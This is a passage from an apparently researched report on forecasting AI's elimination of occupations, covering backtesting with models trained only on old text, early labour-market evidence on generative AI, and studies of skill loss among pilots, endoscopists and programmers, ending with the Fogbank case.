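Here *w* is the share of the distance from the leak-free forecast to the actual outcome that the leak covers. The leak removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the leak-free Brier score. Suppose a leak-free forecast gave an occupation a 10% chance of vanishing, and it vanished. The leak-free score is 0.81. If *w* is 0.5, the forecast rises to 55% and the score falls to about 0.20. This drop is 75% of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would give. If the occupation had survived, the same leak would have improved the score by less than 0.01.

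Leakage of outcomes into a model's training text helps it most with surprising outcomes, which in a test of elimination are the disappearances. A model could appear excellent at predicting disappearances because it vaguely remembers a few. Zhang and Stadie think researchers can still use backtests if they have one sound point of comparison, such as a similar model whose training text ended before the events. No ordinary model's training text ends early enough to provide that comparison for occupations that vanished by 1970.

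### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have recently begun to build language models trained only on text written up to a chosen date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. To check the cutoff, they measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The probabilities were lower for events after 1913, whereas those from a modern model changed little across the centuries.

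Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a larger model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (2026) reports that some later knowledge still got in, including details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the division of Germany. Old documents can carry modern introductions or wrong dates, and Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps and web addresses from theirs.

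Training a model to answer questions can reintroduce modern information. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and acknowledge that this inevitably shaped talkie's behaviour. Luo and colleagues limited their training answers almost entirely to words from the old source text. A cautious forecaster would use the model as it was before this training, though that version only continues text and is awkward to question.

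These models lack information about later events, as the test requires, but they are also less capable. On a set of easy school science questions, Luo and colleagues' model got 43% right and talkie 56%, against 77% for a smaller modern model. Some of that gap arises because the questions assume later knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that removing such questions roughly halved talkie's disadvantage on their own tests. Talkie's description of 2026 includes steamships, railroads and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. If talkie failed to predict the end of the elevator operator's job, that might mean only that it was a poor forecaster.

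Forecasts can also start from more recent dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of old Polish, lists a family called ChronoGPT with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The 1999 version could forecast what would happen to bank tellers and typists without having been trained on text about mobile banking. Researchers can also use such families to measure the effect of hindsight directly. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes training a new model for each year and using it to predict share returns from news headlines. It reports that a model trained on later text appeared to predict better than models trained only on text from before the period being forecast.

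Nobody seems to have used one of these models yet to forecast which occupations would disappear. Telephone and elevator operators would be natural test cases for talkie, since neither occupation had peaked by 1930. Its forecasts would need to beat the two simple rules, and any sign of leaked knowledge about either occupation would invalidate the result.

### Whether old machines are a guide to AI

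Even a perfect backtest measures only how well a method predicts the effects of past machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which bases its projections on historical relationships, writes in *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology has tended to change occupations gradually. Jobs combine tasks in complicated ways, and employers need time to fit new tools into their work even when the technology improves fast. But the bureau warns that if technology advances much more rapidly than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It assumes the historical pace will continue because it has no data on which industries AI would speed up most.

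The strongest reason to expect AI's effects to differ from those of earlier automation is its breadth. The telephone switch could connect calls but couldn't do the restaurant and secretarial jobs that young women moved into. A system that did most office tasks might be able to do both the old job and the new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes many disagreements among economists to differing views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people. It also treats it as uncertain whether AI will create new work for people on a large scale, as some earlier automation did.

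*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations and found AI improving broadly across text-based tasks rather than suddenly mastering a few. The researchers expect this broad improvement to leave fewer areas of work fully protected, but also to take several years, which would make it easier to predict and give governments time to adapt. Their estimates cover only text-based tasks and assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

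More general AI would weaken some warning signs more than others. Having many different tasks protected paralegals from software that only searched documents, but it would protect them much less from a system that could do most of those tasks. Past delays caused by customers' habits, legal rules and the cost of reorganising a business remain relevant because these obstacles don't depend on how general the machine is. Installation may take less time, however, since AT&T had to install new telephones and exchange equipment city by city, while a firm that already has computers can often start using a chatbot the same day.

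Historical data helps least with estimating the base rate, which is the share of occupations AI will eliminate. Suppose a backtest showed that a method catches 80% of the occupations that disappear and wrongly flags 10% of those that survive, and suppose these rates held for AI. If AI eliminated one occupation in 271, 3% of the flagged occupations would disappear, compared with 89% if it eliminated half of all occupations. Data on past machines can't show which of these shares is closer to the truth.

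## What generative AI has changed in work so far

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, generative AI has changed the way many people work, and many companies that use it say they need fewer recruits. It hasn't yet eliminated any occupation. It's less clear whether it has eliminated single activities such as translation, because the evidence comes from chatbot conversations, payrolls, job adverts and interviews with managers, and hardly any of it measures the hours people still spend on those activities.

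*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey in which 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026. About 24% of American businesses with employees used some form of AI by October.

### Handing whole tasks to AI

Anthropic's Economic Index reports use software to sort conversations with Claude by how people use it. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input. Examples include asking Claude to translate a document, or to edit an email and then make it more casual. A conversation counts as augmented if the user and Claude work on something together.

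Use of Claude's website has stayed fairly evenly split between augmentation and automation. The augmented share was 57% in January 2025 and 52% that November, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), and 53% in February 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. Automated use briefly took the lead between January and November 2025. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that September that conversations in which users delegated a complete task had jumped from 27% to 39% of all conversations. By November, the total automated share had fallen back to 45%, according to Anthropic.

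Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate more work to it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) put the automated share of their usage at 77%. PPC Land reports that this share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but attributes the fall to a change in how Anthropic classifies workflows.

People also delegate more when they use Claude Code, a version of Claude that works through a job in the user's own files. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself from 1 to 5, and the rating was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated the same kinds of task more fully. For blog posts, the median conversation in the ordinary chat window had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

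These percentages can't measure elimination, because they cover only conversations with Claude, not the work people do without it. Someone who asks Claude to translate a page might otherwise have translated it themselves, paid a translator or gone without. Human work has disappeared only in the first two cases, but the conversation counts as automated in all three.

Delegation also creates work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company's use of agents, AI systems that carry out long jobs by themselves. By August 2026, agents ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The agents' hours are a poor measure of lost human work because staff can give them jobs that nobody would have done by hand.

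Users don't seem to equate delegating work to AI with losing their jobs. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users from April 2026, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job. They worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third thought the chance of one losing their job was above 60%. About 30% of these users worked in computing or mathematics, against 4% of American workers, so their views aren't typical.

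### Young workers in payroll records

Payroll records give some support to the worry about juniors. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll processor ADP that include each worker's age and detailed occupation. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared how employment changed in each age group. According to Brookings' summary, young workers' employment fell more in the more exposed occupations, while exposure made little difference for older workers.

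The estimated effect has grown with each update. The August 2025 version gave a relative decline of 13% for early-career workers, according to Fortune (2025). The November version gave 16% for those aged 22 to 25, mostly in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than augments workers. These declines are relative to young people's employment in less exposed jobs. If that employment had grown by 10%, a relative decline of 16% would mean that employment in exposed jobs fell by about 8%.

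Revelio Labs, which tracks the workforce through online profiles, repeats the comparison every month. Esposito and Zhang report that by August 2026 the gap in its data had reached 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages. Even 20% is far from a 90% fall, and people in their early twenties make up a small share of most occupations.

Other researchers doubt that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings did fall more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Brookings adds that exposed occupations may differ in other ways, such as how much firms over-hired during the pandemic. The age pattern doesn't establish the cause, because any general hiring slowdown hurts first-time job seekers the most. Seeing whether the gap closes when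 interest rates fall would be more informative.

Vacancies in the British civil service fit the AI explanation somewhat better. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) covers 283,484 vacancies from 2018 to 2026. Eight AI models estimated how much of each listed task current AI could do, and the paper compares 949 groups of posts, each combining a department, profession and grade. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, groups more exposed to AI by this measure had hardly fewer vacancies than others. In the second year, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 10.4% fewer vacancies in a typical group, which had three a month.

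Interest rates probably affect government departments less than they affect firms, and the one-year delay is what one would expect if managers needed time to adopt the new tools. But budget cuts to administrative posts could produce the same pattern. The researchers stress that they did not observe whether departments used AI, and that the link may not be causal.

Results can also depend on how exposure is measured and which outcome is studied. Two studies using the Current Population Survey, the US government's household survey, seemed to contradict each other. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment rose less for workers in exposed occupations, and got broadly the same result with several exposure measures. Dominski and Lee (2025), as described by Lund and colleagues, built a measure and updated it for newer kinds of AI. They found that 10 more points of exposure was associated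 with employment 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points lower.

Both results could be right, because unemployment figures don't always show when an occupation is declining, and they might not have shown the decline of telephone operators. Employment in the occupation is more useful for predicting elimination.

### Hiring less without dismissing people

Interviews with managers suggest that young workers might feel the effect first because companies are reducing hiring more than they are laying people off. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

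One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against its approval rules. Human time spent on reviewing didn't necessarily fall by as much, because the existing reviewers were still there. Suppose a firm employs 100 reviewers, a fifth leave each year, and it used to replace all 20. If it now hires two a year, it has 82 reviewers after one year and about 20 after ten. A firm that never dismisses anyone can eliminate an activity only as fast as people leave, so a sharp cut in hiring may be an early sign of elimination that won't be clear from total employment for years.

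Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives now query its databases themselves, using code written by AI. This combines automation of the coding with transfer of the querying to the executives.

The entry-level share of Anthropic's technical hires has dropped from nearly 30% to 9% since March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays an account in the Guardian. Anthropic attributes the drop to AI. Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the company's motives for reporting this, as it was close to a possible stock market listing. The entry-level share can also fall because a fast-growing firm recruits more experienced people.

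Interviews with a vendor's customers are likely to overstate what the product has done. Brookings warns that companies have reason to attribute decisions to AI that they made for other reasons, since blaming AI for a hiring freeze makes a chief executive look better than admitting to over-hiring. Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory, who worked on both company reports, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect from AI on the American labour market yet. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, according to Fortune (2026).

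The effect may also depend on the kind of task. Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia (2026) examined nearly all American job postings from 2019 to March 2025. After ChatGPT's release, postings for routine roles fell by 13%, while those for analytical, technical and creative roles rose by 20%, as Esposito and Zhang report. Postings aren't hires, but a forecaster who averaged the two kinds of role could easily have missed both changes.

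### Danish records and AI inside firms

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to government records of their pay and hours. Two years after adoption, they found no effect on either and could rule out effects larger than 2%. If firms respond mainly by not recruiting, though, the loss falls on people who never got the job and would not show up in the pay and hours of those who did. The Danish result is therefore compatible with the decline among young Americans. The study also covers only fairly early chatbots.

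*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why AI could take over many tasks yet leave employment nearly unchanged. The researchers used online CVs to find the people who build AI applications at each firm, and a language model to extract what those applications did. They measured the exposure of tasks in the firm's other occupations by how closely the applications resembled them. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the firm's later demand for the related skills was 2% lower.

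The researchers found that exposure to AI had two opposing effects on whole occupations over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5%. A one-standard-deviation increase in how concentrated the exposure was in a few tasks raised that share by about 7.5%, a pattern Schmidt and colleagues also found in patents since 1850. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which added jobs. After all these effects, the occupations that lost most, in business, finance and engineering, lost nearly 2% of their share of employment.

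Successful firms may adopt AI sooner, which would make AI look better for jobs than it is. To address this, Hampole and colleagues used the universities from which each firm had long recruited. In their example, one bank hires mostly from Boston University and another from Wharton. If Boston University starts producing more AI graduates, AI becomes cheaper for the first bank, regardless of that bank's prospects.

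The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover AI from before ChatGPT. The researchers expect the same forces to apply to generative AI, though a system that can do most of a job leaves workers fewer other tasks to move to.

### Two explanations for an absence of change

Esposito and Zhang looked for an effect across whole industries, using official records of jobs gained and lost at individual workplaces. Between the end of 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, existing workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, and new workplaces more than made up for the loss. Existing workplaces lost 14.7% in industries whose exposure to language models was one standard deviation above average and 12.5% in those one standard deviation below. Each standard deviation of exposure was therefore associated with 1.1 points more job loss, with a standard error of 1.9, so the true difference could be zero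 or nearly five points.

The result could mean that AI has had no effect on payrolls, or that it is removing work too gradually to show up in payroll figures. Esposito and Zhang simulated a 50% rise in AI's efficiency. If the whole gain arrived at once, while existing businesses needed time to expand, paid hours would immediately fall by 4.6%. Payroll figures show no such drop. If the gain were spread over seven years, roughly the pace the researchers infer from AI use so far, paid hours would fall by at most 0.23% and recover in about the seventh year.

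Nobody could tell a 0.23% dip from no dip, so only a sudden effect is ruled out. Esposito and Zhang expect a real effect to appear first within occupations and in the hiring of beginners, as in the ADP data. Industry-level data can also miss shifts between occupations. For example, an insurer could replace its claims clerks with programmers and keep the same number of staff.

### New work reaches the records late

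Payrolls record a lost job within months, but new work can take years to appear. Someone who starts a business with AI's help, for example, may work alone for a long time before hiring anyone. Esposito and Zhang calculated that if new work took one to three years on average to reach the statistics, the dip of 0.23% would look like 0.6% to 1.0%, and the recovery would seem to take up to 12 years instead of about seven.

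Some growth has occurred outside payrolls. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private employers added a net 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and the count doesn't link them to AI. Two 2026 studies cited by Esposito and Zhang provide better evidence of a link. They found that 10% to 20% more new firms formed in industries where AI helps most with starting a firm.

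Occupational lists also lag behind changes in work. Lund and colleagues point out that O\*NET has no separate category for people who label data and evaluate answers to train AI systems. According to New York Times figures that Esposito and Zhang cite, one company pays about 30,000 contractors for such work. Esposito and Zhang both work for micro1, which is in the same business, so they have an interest in the view that AI creates jobs that statistics miss.

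This delay affects estimates of total employment more than predictions of elimination. If people stop transcribing recordings, that activity is gone even if AI training creates thousands of new jobs. Payroll data can still overstate an activity's decline if employers move the work to freelancers, whose hours payrolls don't record.

### Four candidates for elimination

Freelance marketplaces can show falling demand early, since a client can stop buying one task without firing anyone. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work for OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared over 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with Upwork job postings in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. The table gives some categories' shares of all postings.

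| Upwork category | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.39% | 1.09% | −22% |
| Customer service and tech support | 1.12% | 1.23% | +10% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| Mobile app development | 5.54% | 7.81% | +41% |

Content writing, which had already been shrinking, fell the most of these five. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, postings for it fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. Content writing is also much more common in ChatGPT conversations than on Upwork. Clients apparently now draft their own blog posts with a chatbot, so the change is partly automation and partly a transfer of work from freelancers to clients.

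Of 63 categories, 43 fitted this pattern, either losing share where people used ChatGPT heavily or gaining share where they didn't. About half would do so by chance. The other 20 went the opposite way, so heavy chatbot use is only a rough guide to falling demand for freelancers.

Of the four activities that forecasters most often expect to vanish, transcription has the clearest decline on Upwork. The Upwork category that covers it also includes data entry, so transcription alone could be falling faster. If the category's share kept falling by 22% a year, it would take between nine and ten years to reach a tenth of its 2025 level. Transcription is being automated, since machines now produce the transcripts, but the postings don't show how many hours people spend correcting them.

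**Routine translation.** The original text largely determines its translation, and Anthropic rates translation among the outputs that leave Claude the least discretion. Yet Broady and colleagues estimate that the number of American interpreters and translators fell by only 9% between 2019 and 2024. Translation isn't among the 15 categories that lost the most share on Upwork in the past year, although demand could have fallen earlier.

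About 44% of the translations people request from Claude are for personal use and 42% are for work. Many of the personal ones are probably of texts that nobody would have paid to have translated, so Claude adds translations without replacing a translator. In professional work, the most likely change is that translators revise machine drafts instead of writing their own. Drafting might then disappear while translators keep their jobs, a change that can't be seen in headcounts.

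The evidence on first-line customer support points to both augmentation and automation. Chin and colleagues cite workplace studies in which AI made support staff more productive, with the largest gains among the least experienced. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's interviews, reports that nine of the 58 companies had cut outsourcing in areas including customer support, software development and legal work. That suggests automation, though the nine may not all have cut support. Much outsourced support is done abroad, so those job losses would not show up in American payroll data.

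The support category gained share on Upwork, and about 6.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations also fell into it. Some of these conversations may come from support staff drafting replies, and others from people fixing a problem themselves instead of contacting a company. In the second case, the work would have moved to the customer, and the company's support records would show only that fewer people had called.

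Writing code by hand is probably the strongest candidate for elimination. Coding made up 35% of use in Anthropic's February 2026 data, according to The Decoder, and it is moving towards Claude Code, where people delegate the most. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work. By October 2026, employees were spending about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny.

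Demand for software has held up better than typing code by hand. Web development's share of Upwork postings fell by nearly two percentage points in a year, but mobile development's share rose by slightly more, and software testing's share also rose. Typing code by hand might soon disappear at the most advanced firms, while AI augments software development as a whole. These figures don't measure how many hours programmers still spend typing code.

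Coding is also spreading to people who were never programmers, much as typing spread to other workers when typists' jobs disappeared. In the first report in OpenAI's series on work, 43.5% of the work messages that researchers could match to an occupation's activities involved tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. Huxiu describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had no programming experience but built a program to monitor filtration. The operations director at a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard the same way, but gave up after working out what it would cost.

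## Loss of skill when people stop practising

People can lose a skill in three ways when they stop practising it. A trained person's skill may decay. A newcomer may never learn the skill because a machine does the work that used to teach it. Or a whole society may forget the skill because the people who had it have retired or died and left too little in writing. A refresher course can help a pilot who is out of practice, but it can't help a beginner, and a society that has forgotten the skill has no one to teach it.

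Little of the evidence on skill loss comes from activities that have ended. Researchers mostly study people who still fly planes, examine patients or write programs with a machine's help, and test them without it. The main exceptions are experiments in which people stop practising altogether, and the case of a nuclear weapons material that the United States stopped making and later needed again.

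### How fast trained skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from about 50 articles, covering 8,719 people. In each study, people learned a task, took a test, and took it again after some time without practising. The paper measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. Someone who was average after training and then lost one standard deviation would rank at about the 16th percentile of the freshly trained group.

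The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations. For breaks of more than a year it was 1.27, which would put the average person near the 10th percentile of the freshly trained group, but that figure comes from only three results. The abstract gives 1.4 for the same breaks, which doesn't match the paper's table. The paper also describes people as performing after a year at "less than 92%" of their earlier level. This makes the loss sound mild, and an effect size can't be converted into a share of performance. The 92% probably comes from the loss of 1.4, which puts the average person at about the 8th percentile, below 92% of the freshly trained group.

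Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on studies from the same era, but kept only tests that required a physical action and left out tests of factual knowledge. The table compares the two sets of results, using Tatel's accuracy figures.

| Time without practice | Arthur: number of results | Arthur: loss | Tatel: number of results | Tatel: loss |
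|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 89 | 1.01 | 91 | 0.13 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 | 14 | 0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 | 67 | 0.71 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 | 6 | 1.12 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 | 7 | 2.51 |

The older analysis found a far larger loss in the first week without practice, the period for which both analyses have the most results. This suggests that much of the rapid early forgetting it measured was of knowledge rather than practised movements. Both analyses found large losses after six months, but from few results.

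*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), apparently the journal version of Tatel's work, gives a steadier estimate by adding newer studies, for a total of 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of what they gained from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. These rates can't stay constant for long, because over ten years they would imply a loss of nearly ten standard deviations in accuracy, far more than training would have added.

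Skills do not all decline at the same rate. Even after allowing for the length of the break, Tatel attributes 83% of the variation among the accuracy results to real differences between studies. A separate analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with the length of the break.

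These studies come closest to showing what happens to a person whose activity has ended, because the participants did stop. But 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues used came from laboratories, where people learned the task only for the study. In Tatel's collection, 44% of the breaks were shorter than a week and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. Someone who had typed for twenty years might lose the skill far more slowly. Earlier reviewers thought that practice beyond the point of competence, called overlearning, was among the best protections against decay. Arthur and colleagues found that it made little difference, but only 30 of their results included any information on it.

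Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost less skill on physical tasks than on mental ones, with average losses of 0.75 and 1.15. A study of experienced airline pilots found a similar difference.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

On a modern airliner, the autopilot works the controls and a flight management computer follows a route that the crew enters before departure. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer.

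The pilots' ability to control the aircraft was mostly intact. With the autopilot and its guidance off, they left the assigned course once in 48 assignments while arriving at the airport. They strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed in 15% of cases, compared with 8% with the autopilot on. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 38% of their speed assignments in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

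The pilots did much worse when Casner and colleagues asked them to navigate without the computer, using older equipment that picks up signals from radio beacons. All but one remembered how to tune the equipment, but only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where to give up the landing, and three went below the minimum safe altitude on the chart. The pilots had lost track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally works out for them.

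The researchers then made instruments fail, after secretly turning off the system that warns of such failures. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Five didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and all five drifted from their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who did compare also drifted. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

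Nobody had tested these pilots before automation, so the study can't show directly that they got worse. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly on beacon navigation and none practised it any more, so their skill probably decayed, but some may never have been good at it. In an older experiment described by Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and sense of the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. So the same kinds of skill seem to fade whether people stop completely or let a machine do the work.

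Casner and colleagues think pilots could keep these skills by following closely what the computer does. During the flights, they asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in performance. But some pilots might be both less attentive and worse at navigating for reasons unrelated to automation, and 16 people are too few to settle the matter. Extra practice isn't a sure remedy either, since pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others.

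People still fly planes, with help, but these 16 pilots had effectively stopped navigating by beacon. Their occupation, job title and training records did not show this.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors who had got used to this help did worse without it.

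Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, which switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from about three months before the system arrived and three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the tool. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

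The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience, so inexperience can't explain the drop. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI (Rogelberg, 2025).

The study's design is weaker than its connection with a randomised trial suggests. The trial randomised which patients had AI on a given day, but not which doctors got used to AI, because all four centres adopted it. A sound comparison would need similar centres that went without AI over the same months. Without them, anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. For example, the patients were slightly younger and included more men, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

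Workload changed more, rising 74% from 795 examinations before the AI arrived to 1,382, with and without AI, in a period of similar length afterwards. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers didn't test the effect of workload. Other measures of quality held steady. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These are rare, however, so a study of this size could easily miss a change.

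Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for instance by waiting for the screen to mark a spot, and that might reverse within weeks. The study has no later period without AI to show whether the doctors lost skill or changed their habits. It was also limited to one AI system and very experienced doctors, according to The Decoder. Less experienced doctors might lose more skill, or might learn from the spots the system marks.

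If the drop is real, trials may also overstate how much AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The doctors working without AI in such trials may use it on other days. If that use had lowered their unaided detection rate by 6 points, about three-quarters of the apparent benefit would come from the comparison group getting worse. Nobody has shown that this happened, but trials could check by including doctors who had never used the tool.

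### Newcomers who never learn

People can lose a skill only after they have learned it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how using AI affects people who are still learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. The other half had only web search and the instructions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

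The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower than the group without it. That is 15% of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin's paper gives the gap as 17%. InfoQ (2026) reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. Their median was three errors, against one in the AI group. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, because several people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

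The results varied widely with how people used the assistant, which the researchers learned by watching screen recordings:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
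| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took about as long. This supports a common objection to warnings about lost skill, that AI can teach people who use it to learn. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so more curious or more capable people may have chosen the better ways, and each group had between two and seven people. A proper test would randomly assign people to a tool designed to explain or a tool designed to do the work. The title of a school mathematics experiment by Bastani and co-authors (2025), *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, also implies that the tool's design matters. Some companies already offer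 learning modes, but Shen and Tamkin didn't test them.

The trial covers about an hour of work and a quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the gap would persist over months of using the library. The participants received a flat $150 and had less reason to learn than someone who needed Trio for a job. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience by the paper's count, though InfoQ describes them as mostly junior. Since they were new to the library but already knew how to program, a true beginner who delegates everything might learn much less.

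In early pilots, a quarter or more of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment service and recorded participants' screens. This makes the result more credible, as does their work with Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and has no commercial interest in finding that they harm learning.

Shen and Tamkin cite similar findings, including a study in which consultants without technical training did better at data science tasks with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they lost access. The consultants had never acquired the skill, so they hadn't lost it. A company that looked only at their output would not have noticed that they lacked it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) addresses the problem of measuring skill. Trials measure learning only in small groups, and records of how millions of people use AI don't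 measure it at all, so nobody has yet shown that skills are eroding on a large scale.

All of this evidence concerns activities that people still do with help. When an activity ends, newcomers get no practice at all. This loss of practice may already be starting in some occupations where companies are hiring fewer beginners, because people learn much of a trade in their first job.

### Fogbank

A society can lose a skill without anybody's ability fading. Suppose the people who practise a trade are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and nobody new joins. Half will have retired after 20 years and all after 40.

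The best-documented modern case is Fogbank, a material in the W76 warhead that American submarines carry. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by congressional investigators, explains what happened when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had to make it again. The government produced Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s, and later dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. By 2000, when NNSA began refurbishing the warheads, few records of the process remained, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

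NNSA recognised the danger from the start. It planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of trial runs, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped for a time after 2003, when the money went to other weapons, although work there showed that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product. NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead had warned that such assumptions are often wrong.

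In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" didn't solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop the substitute after all
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas and its technicians ready while they waited

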